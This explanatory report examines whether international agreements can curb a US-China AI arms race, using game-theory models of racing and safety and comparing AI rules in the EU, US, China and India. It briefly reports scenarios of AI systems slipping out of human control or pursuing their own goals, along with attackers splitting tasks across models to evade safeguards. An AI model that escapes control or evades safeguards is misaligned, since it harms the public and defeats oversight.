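# Can international agreements restrain an AI arms race between states with different ethical standards?

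## What is the AI arms race, and what would it mean to manage it?

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up AI development or military use because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The United States and China are the main competitors, and American officials often use the phrase. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both guests disliked the framing. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thought that it was too simplistic. R. David Edelman of MIT saw some truth in it for China, but thought that American officials use it more to justify policies after the fact.

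The phrase "AI arms race" covers three contests. States compete to put AI to military use, companies compete to build the most capable models, and economies compete to profit from the technology. The gaps between competitors differ considerably across the three, and a limit that slowed one contest might not affect the others.

### Who competes, and how close they are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build it include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Most of the top American models are closed, which means customers can use but not download them. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Analysts therefore often use the gap between open-weight and closed models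 as a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

That gap is a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of measurement, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Raschka notes that the closed labs may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

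Other measures of the lag give different figures. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities, and its *Leading AI companies* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a few points at the top of a scale can take months to gain. For example, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for the Chinese model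 at its launch, against 58 for the leading closed model.

The American lead is far wider in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips and any computing that those companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China cannot easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute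 as Nvidia in 2026.

Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier on much less hardware. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) attributes this to more efficient models, smuggled chips, overseas computing capacity, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to how good its models are.

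Who leads the economic contest depends on what is measured. American companies earn and spend far more. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years. But Chan argues that Beijing's policymakers are more interested in putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices than in developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning systems that can do almost any mental task that a person can. He describes the country as running "several different AI races" in efficiency, adoption and robotics. China does well in some of these. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and in 2025 China added more than 540 gigawatts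 of generating capacity, which data centres need. Europe is largely a customer in this contest, and a worried one. Edelman told Brookings that the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about European dependence on American firms that might one day cut off access.

Military competition is the hardest to measure, because armed forces do not publish test results for their best systems, but spending and organisation give some idea of its scale. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he presented as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is not yet fully established. The Pentagon aims to establish it by October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,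 2026) describes work still under way in December. The Pentagon has also requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme in fiscal 2027, including $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more. The aim is to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Strictly defined, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, and many of today's attack drones still need an operator for that.

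Russia and Ukraine are also competitors, and other armed forces are reacting in large part to their war. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how AI-enabled command systems and cheap semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East, while China draws on its industrial base to become a world-class military power. It also identifies eight bottlenecks that slow American adoption, so budgets probably overstate the AI that troops actually have. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a consultancy's finding that China now outspends the United States on military equipment, but the finding covers equipment of every kind and is weak evidence about AI.

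The contests overlap. Chinese researchers have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters, 2026). But it helps to treat the contests separately when writing rules. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations) that autonomous weapons and the safety of frontier AI are different problems. A drone does not need a frontier model to recognise a tank, so a cap on the largest models would not affect such drones, and banning them would not limit the models.

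### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Chan describes an example involving computer chips in his testimony. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, built by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, partly to keep American technology from strengthening China's armed forces. The measures shocked Beijing, and Chinese policymakers made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the whole supply chain. Before 2023, Nvidia held at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it, and Chinese labs were working with Chinese chipmakers on systems that use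 no American technology. If this continues, Washington will have less leverage over Chinese AI than it had before the restrictions.

The case is an imperfect example. China founded one of its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and the other in 2000, and set itself ambitious targets in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing effort. They have also slowed Chinese AI in the near term, as their designers hoped. The United States had motives besides safety, since Chan lists keeping an edge in frontier models among the goals of US policy. Reassurance can do much less to calm a state that wants to be ahead than one that wants to be safe.

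Military budgets show similar reasoning. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when it recommends extra money for drones and much else. A Chinese planner who reads about millions of American drones has a reason to ask for more too. Game theorists have built formal models of this logic.

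### What "managing" a race can mean

Managing a race need not mean stopping it. The options below run from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Talking. Officials meet regularly or keep a line open for emergencies, so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack. Nobody gives up a capability.
2. Sharing information about test results, accidents or misuse. Allies already do this: the British and American institutes jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model for UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chan suggests that Washington and Beijing might share warnings of suspicious use, because an attacker can split a job between American and Chinese models to get round each company's safeguards.
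3. Agreeing rules of use. States keep the technology but promise not to use it in certain ways, for instance not to let a weapon attack people without a human decision. When the parties prohibit a specific use or behaviour outright, diplomats speak of a red line.
4. Capping capabilities. States agree not to build systems above some limit, which might be the amount of compute that goes into training a model.
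5. Joint development. States build the most advanced systems together, in a shared institution, and so have no separate lead to protect.

States can talk and share information while still racing at full speed. Chan recommends both in the same testimony where he explains how America can win. These measures may make a race less dangerous, but only a cap or joint development would directly slow it. Rules of use fall somewhere in between, depending on how useful the thing they forbid is.

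An agreement at any of these levels can be binding, creating duties under international law, or non-binding, recording only a political commitment. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, gives an example of each: the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which was the first legally binding treaty on AI, and the political declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She wants more binding agreements but notes that the convention lacks a robust system for reporting on compliance or enforcing it, so legal force alone does not make states comply. Much depends on verification, meaning how parties check each other's compliance, such as through inspections, satellite images or records of chip sales. A non-binding agreement that all parties can verify may well hold better than a treaty without verification.

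The procedure for reaching an agreement matters too. Some international bodies decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, works this way. Consensus gives the major military powers a reason to keep participating, but it also lets any one of them block the result.

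### Ethical standards and the obstacles to agreement

A jurisdiction's ethical standards are its stated principles, binding laws and military rules on what people may and may not use AI for. Principles, such as the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, are broad and commit a government to little. Laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, bind companies and officials. Military rules set out how armed forces may use AI, including how much human control they must keep, meaning human judgement and the ability to intervene when they use force. Governments can agree on one of these kinds of standards and differ on another. For example, two governments may endorse the same statement about human dignity but give their armies quite different orders, and the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems.

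A state may reject a limit on AI because of its ethics or for other reasons. Suppose that the United States and China discuss a cap on advanced AI and one of them refuses. It may hold different values and think the cap wrong in itself, perhaps because it would delay new medicines or give governments too much power over research. It may be willing to accept the cap but distrust its rival to keep it. Or the two may have conflicting interests, which can lead either to object for reasons unrelated to ethics. A cap that froze each country's stock of chips would preserve an American advantage of roughly seven to one, so China would have strong reason to reject it. A cap on the abilities of models, set at today's frontier, would let Chinese labs draw level within months, so the United States would object.

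Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Better inspection helps with distrust, but it doesn't help a state that would lose from the deal even if everyone complied. That state needs different terms or something in return. Where values differ, negotiators can look for a rule that each side accepts for its own reasons, or leave the disputed matter out. Asking what would make a state agree is one way to tell which obstacle is present.

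Governments rarely make it easy to tell these obstacles apart, because citing a principle sounds better than citing an interest. Edelman told Brookings that both countries use the language of a race to advance other objectives, and Csernatoni describes states and companies competing to write standards that suit themselves. An ethical objection is therefore fairly weak evidence that ethics is the obstacle. The obstacles also reinforce one another, since a government that finds a rival's political system abhorrent will fear the rival's lead more and believe its promises less. But distrust and conflicting interests could keep two states racing even if they held the same principles.

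## Why would states race when all of them might prefer restraint?

Two states can end up racing even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back, but only if its rival does too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis applied both games to the security dilemma in 1978. Negotiators need to know which game they are in, because assurances that would end a race in a stag hunt may not end one in a prisoner's dilemma.

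### The two games

Here is an example of each game. Higher numbers are better for the state that receives them.

| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state's expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from restraint and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p from racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 whatever p is, so the state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back. Both states therefore race and get 2, though both could have had 3. A prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement to change the payoffs, for instance through a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

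In the stag hunt, if p is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one half. The game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both states hold back, and in the other, both race. If each state can convince the other that it will probably hold back, restraint doesn't require punishment.

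The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen. If holding back alone meant domination by the rival, scored at −10 instead of 1, a state would have to be more than 92% sure that the other side would also hold back. If mutual restraint were scored at 10 instead of 4, with the other scores unchanged, it would only have to be more than 12.5% sure. States that sincerely want a pause may therefore need a lot of assurance or very little, depending on how they value these outcomes.

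States also face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they choose every year, and each threatens to race forever if the other cheats once. A state that cheats then gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year, so restraint holds if each state values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's. But the threat won't deter cheating if a one-year lead could decide the race permanently.

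### Which game are states playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. That conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition omits the risk of disaster, which is the main reason to pause.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. It argues that this premise makes racing ruinous. A rival that feared such an advantage might attack the data centres before the project finished. The builder might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat a superpower's armed forces. The few people in charge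 of the system could also overthrow their own country's democracy. The paper concludes that two states that understood these risks would prefer that neither built superintelligence, which makes the situation a stag hunt.

They also explain why such states might race anyway. For example, the United States might see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. It would stop if something reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

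Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect. Two entries in their payoff table seem to be swapped, since the printed version makes restraint the best choice in every case. With those entries switched to match their text, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is low because they score lone restraint at 0 and a mutual race at 1, which treats the two as almost equally bad. Someone who expects most races to end without catastrophe would score them much further apart and want far more assurance of the rival's restraint.

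Which game the states are playing depends largely on how dangerous they believe racing to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states expect a catastrophe to do relatively little harm, both race, especially when they are close to level. If they expect it to do very great harm, both pause without needing a treaty. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the team concedes that the room for a stable pause currently seems limited. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding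 shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### Enmity and safety

In the two games, a state either races or doesn't. Real developers can also choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice.

In a simple model of the race, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0, if it does not care who succeeds, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad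 as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result takes a few lines to derive. Call the difference in capability the lead.

1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. Its project would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − lead.
2. If the laggard stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the laggard gets (1 − e)s.
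3. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − lead. Rearranged, this means that s can be no higher than lead / e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. It chooses lead / e, or 1 if that is smaller.

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2 it produces the following:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
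| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The laggard then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and just under 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose.

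Different values can make a race more dangerous by increasing enmity between rivals. A government that expects its rival to spread values it abhors has more to lose if the rival wins, so the race becomes more dangerous even when the technology and the lead are the same. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes the view that the moral vision of whichever country masters AI first will spread worldwide. Katzke and Futerman identify the fear that authoritarianism will defeat liberal democracy as the most common reason Americans give for racing.

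However, enmity measures the whole loss from a rival's victory, whatever the cause, and reducing it need not depend on ethical agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, as well as agreeing on common aims.

In the model, every team has the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the laggard's. How careful the leader can be without losing its lead depends on how much the laggard fears the leader's victory. If the United States is ahead, this depends on what Beijing expects from an American win, so American promises of lasting dominance make it harder for American labs to be careful.

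### When knowing more about a rival helps

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. They compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a ceiling, and a higher ceiling means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

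| Ceiling | Enmity | Nobody's known | Only own known | All known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest. Which of the other two columns is safer depends on the row. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a close contest makes them reckless, even if they are strong. Openness therefore increases the danger in the top row, where enmity is at its maximum, but reduces it in the bottom row. The paper's summary leaves out this exception, though it appears in the text.

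In this model the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which the Journal of Conflict Resolution printed in its 2024 volume, relax that assumption. Two states again trade safety against performance, and a disaster again hurts both equally. But luck now plays a part, and a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how much. A state with performance k wins against a rival with performance j with probability

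e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mj)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.2, the better state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one and gives the same rule for the leader's safety.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety gives a state a larger gain in its chance of winning. Greater enmity lowers safety or leaves it unchanged, whatever the states know about capabilities. The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance through risky tests, because each state's precautions reduce its own chance of winning but also protect its rivals. When decisiveness is low or moderate, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. In the case the researchers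 plot, where enmity is 0.9, secrecy becomes safer only once decisiveness (m) exceeds about 6.

Sharing information about capabilities helps when it reveals a wide gap, since a state that knows it is far behind may give up. It also helps early in a field's development, when nobody knows what will work. It does harm when it shows two hostile states that they are nearly level and close to the finish. The United States and China are months apart at the frontier, so if their governments also believe the finish is near, publishing capabilities is risky under the model.

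Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of these effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged about mass-producing missiles. The United States could not check the boast, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the contest was close, and it pushed Washington to hurry a programme it had not treated as urgent. These readings are plausible, but the researchers chose one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

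These results are not evidence against inspections, because in both models each state chooses its level of safety once and there is no agreement to check. Telling a rival how good your best AI system is differs from showing it that you have kept a promise. The same paper notes that information can help states that make agreements and respond to each other's behaviour over time.

The researchers suggest that values may also matter in a second way. Democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to limit casualties in war, so they may also mind a technological disaster more. If so, a democracy would race less safely against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it would have to keep up with a rival that takes fewer precautions. But care over battlefield casualties is weak evidence of care over AI accidents, and China's rulers have their own reasons to fear losing control.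 *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

### How far to trust the models

The argument for racing depends most on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that a superintelligent China could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) includes an interview with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real but doubts the decisive advantage, and says nuclear specialists find it hard to accept. A Lowy Institute writer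 who studies China's technology is also sceptical. If they are right, enmity is lower than the racing argument assumes. The contest would also continue after one side gets ahead, so the threat of future retaliation would matter again. But governments act on what they believe, and Bessent is a senior member of the US government.

Most of the models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be players. Extra competitors usually increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for open information, with enmity and the ceiling both set to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. American labs also race one another, as Kyle Chan told Brookings, so reassurance from Beijing alone would not remove their reasons to hurry.

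Some results change when the players move more than once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hiding capabilities could protect rivals in a single decisive contest, but here it makes a slower pace harder to maintain. Leaders and laggards may also be able to trade. *The IAEA Solution* models a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

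The earlier results also leave doubt about how the size of the gap affects safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this for moderately hostile rivals, since the laggard then avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report related work in which a wider gap can raise the risk between bitter enemies. Anyone who wants the United States to stay far ahead for safety reasons needs to show that enmity is low enough for the lead to help.

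The models may also understate the harm from speed, because they treat safety as a choice that each team makes at the end, whereas researchers need time to work out how to make a system safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when actors race, they spend less time at each level of capability and so make less safety progress before reaching the next.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a race roughly as the theory expects. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which supports the worry that states will take more risks when they are losing. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is more encouraging, because someone who responds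 to restraint can be reassured by it, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the other side's restraint should make no difference. However, volunteers in a simplified game are in a very different position from the leaders who make national security decisions.

### Is there a race at all?

Many China specialists share Chan's view that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about AGI, and some conclude that the premise of a race is wrong. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race to AGI misleading. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports a Chinese academic's account of hundreds of small and medium-sized firms competing to sell useful products, with little sign that AGI drives Party policy. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes,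 adds that each country imagines the future it is equipped for. Chinese researchers, who have robots but few chips, expect AGI to emerge slowly through contact with the physical world, while Americans, who have the chips, expect a sudden explosion in software.

Some analysts argue that talk of a race helps to produce one. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and a congressional committee treated that success as evidence of leaks in the controls. Chinese state media cited the same chip as evidence that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate. Edelman raised with Brookings the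 possibility that American restrictions and rhetoric had strengthened the nationalist camp in Beijing. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass warns that if both governments see AI only as a race, each will read every action by the other as a threat.

Some of those who promote the idea of an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the heads of Palantir and Scale AI urged Washington to beat China while their companies were winning large defence contracts. But people who deny the race can have interests too. Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, calls for rivalry without domination in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. That argument suits a country that is behind at the frontier and would like the leader to ease off.

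The reply is that China now wants AGI too. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is combining the pursuit of general intelligence with the spread of AI through the economy, and quotes Alibaba's chief executive saying that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* says that the two countries are racing to build AGI. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder made clear that he is devoted to building AGI, and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to train itself fully. There is less evidence about the government's own aims than about the companies'. The claim that China is not pursuing AGI was reasonable in 2025, but by December 2026 it was no longer true of the leading Chinese labs.

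States that fear each other's progress can race without sharing a goal, so the dispute over goals matters less than it seems. Even if China cares mostly about using AI in factories and American labs care mostly about AGI, each country's progress could still alarm the other.

Beliefs matter most in a stag hunt. An American government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint below its threshold will race even if it would prefer a mutual pause, and its racing then gives Beijing a reason to be just as pessimistic. Thompson often hears the argument that America cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many people in the AI industry have told him that they are not China experts and then defended America's strategy on those grounds.

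## How do the main jurisdictions' ethical standards for AI differ?

The governments that matter most in AI have all published principles saying that it should be safe, fair and under human control, but their rules are quite different. They disagree about whether the police may scan faces in a crowd, which political answers a chatbot may give, and what a company must do before it releases its most capable model. The depth of these disagreements matters because different values can increase enmity between rivals and so make a race more dangerous.

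India is a large democracy with no general AI law, and it shares some concerns with each of the EU, the United States and China.

| Jurisdiction | Main texts | Whom they bind | Stated aims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI Act (2024), amended in July 2026 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Health, safety, fundamental rights, innovation |
| US (federal) | AI Action Plan (July 2025), Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal agencies | Innovation, national security, global dominance |
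| China | Generative AI measures (2023), AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | The measures bind services offered to the public; the framework binds nobody | National security, the public interest, citizens' rights, development |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Nobody, though older laws apply to AI | Trust, inclusion, innovation |

The EU's law has the widest reach. The adopted law, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers companies anywhere in the world if they offer AI in the EU or if people there use what their systems produce. It exempts military systems and those used only for national security. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring credit, are legal but subject to checks.

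The United States has no comparable federal law. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), California and New York have nevertheless passed laws on frontier models, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state laws. Foreign negotiators therefore face different American standards at the federal and state levels.

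China regulates AI piece by piece. Its most important rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA. They place equal emphasis on development and security, and they exempt research and companies' internal use. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, is aimed at an international audience. Its thirteen points call for safe and controllable AI, help for developing countries and respect for national sovereignty, which means, among other things, that foreigners should not dictate what China's chatbots may discuss.

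India's guidelines, published in November 2025, set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". The government decided that existing laws on data, consumer protection and online content were enough for now.

### Biometric surveillance

Europe restricts the police more than the other three do. Holistic AI's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the relevant article of the AI Act as amended. Police may not use live facial recognition, or other live biometric identification, in public places except for one of the following purposes:

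- to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of a list of crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall as an example of an illegal use. The law also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, reading workers' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to guess someone's race,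 politics, religion or sexual orientation. The stated reason is to protect fundamental rights.

These rules have gaps. The ban on identification covers only live use, so the police may still use facial recognition on recorded footage. That use counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses. The law does not cover intelligence agencies.

In the United States, no federal statute bans live facial recognition by the police. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans, and some cities forbid their own police to use the technology. But American police forces are customers of Clearview AI, which built its database by scraping billions of photographs. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. American restrictions on the technology are usually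 meant to protect privacy or prevent wrongful arrests.

Chinese law is tougher on companies than many outsiders assume. Under rules in force since June 2025, a company that uses facial recognition must have a specific purpose and a real need for it, usually has to get consent, and must offer another way to prove identity. Cameras in public places must serve public security, but this hardly restricts the police, who want them for that purpose. A shopper in Shanghai may therefore have better legal protection from a shop's cameras than one in most American states, but far less from the government's.

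India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, but no specific law governs police use of facial recognition. The data protection act of 2023 also lets the central government exempt its agencies on grounds such as sovereignty and public order.

The four jurisdictions agree more about how companies should use AI than about how the state should. They disagree about the state partly because their values differ, since a government that sees surveillance as a service to public order won't see it as a necessary evil. But every government also has an interest in watching people, and the exceptions in the European law reflect that interest.

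### Political speech

The main jurisdictions differ most over politics. China's measures require generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

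A national standard, in effect since November 2025, sets numerical requirements for these duties and lists 31 kinds of risky content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard.

1. The company samples each source of training data. If more than 5% of a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use it.
2. It keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or sensitive keywords and updates it every week.
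3. It tests the model with at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of them.
4. It tests refusals with two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse the questions in one set and must not refuse those in the other.

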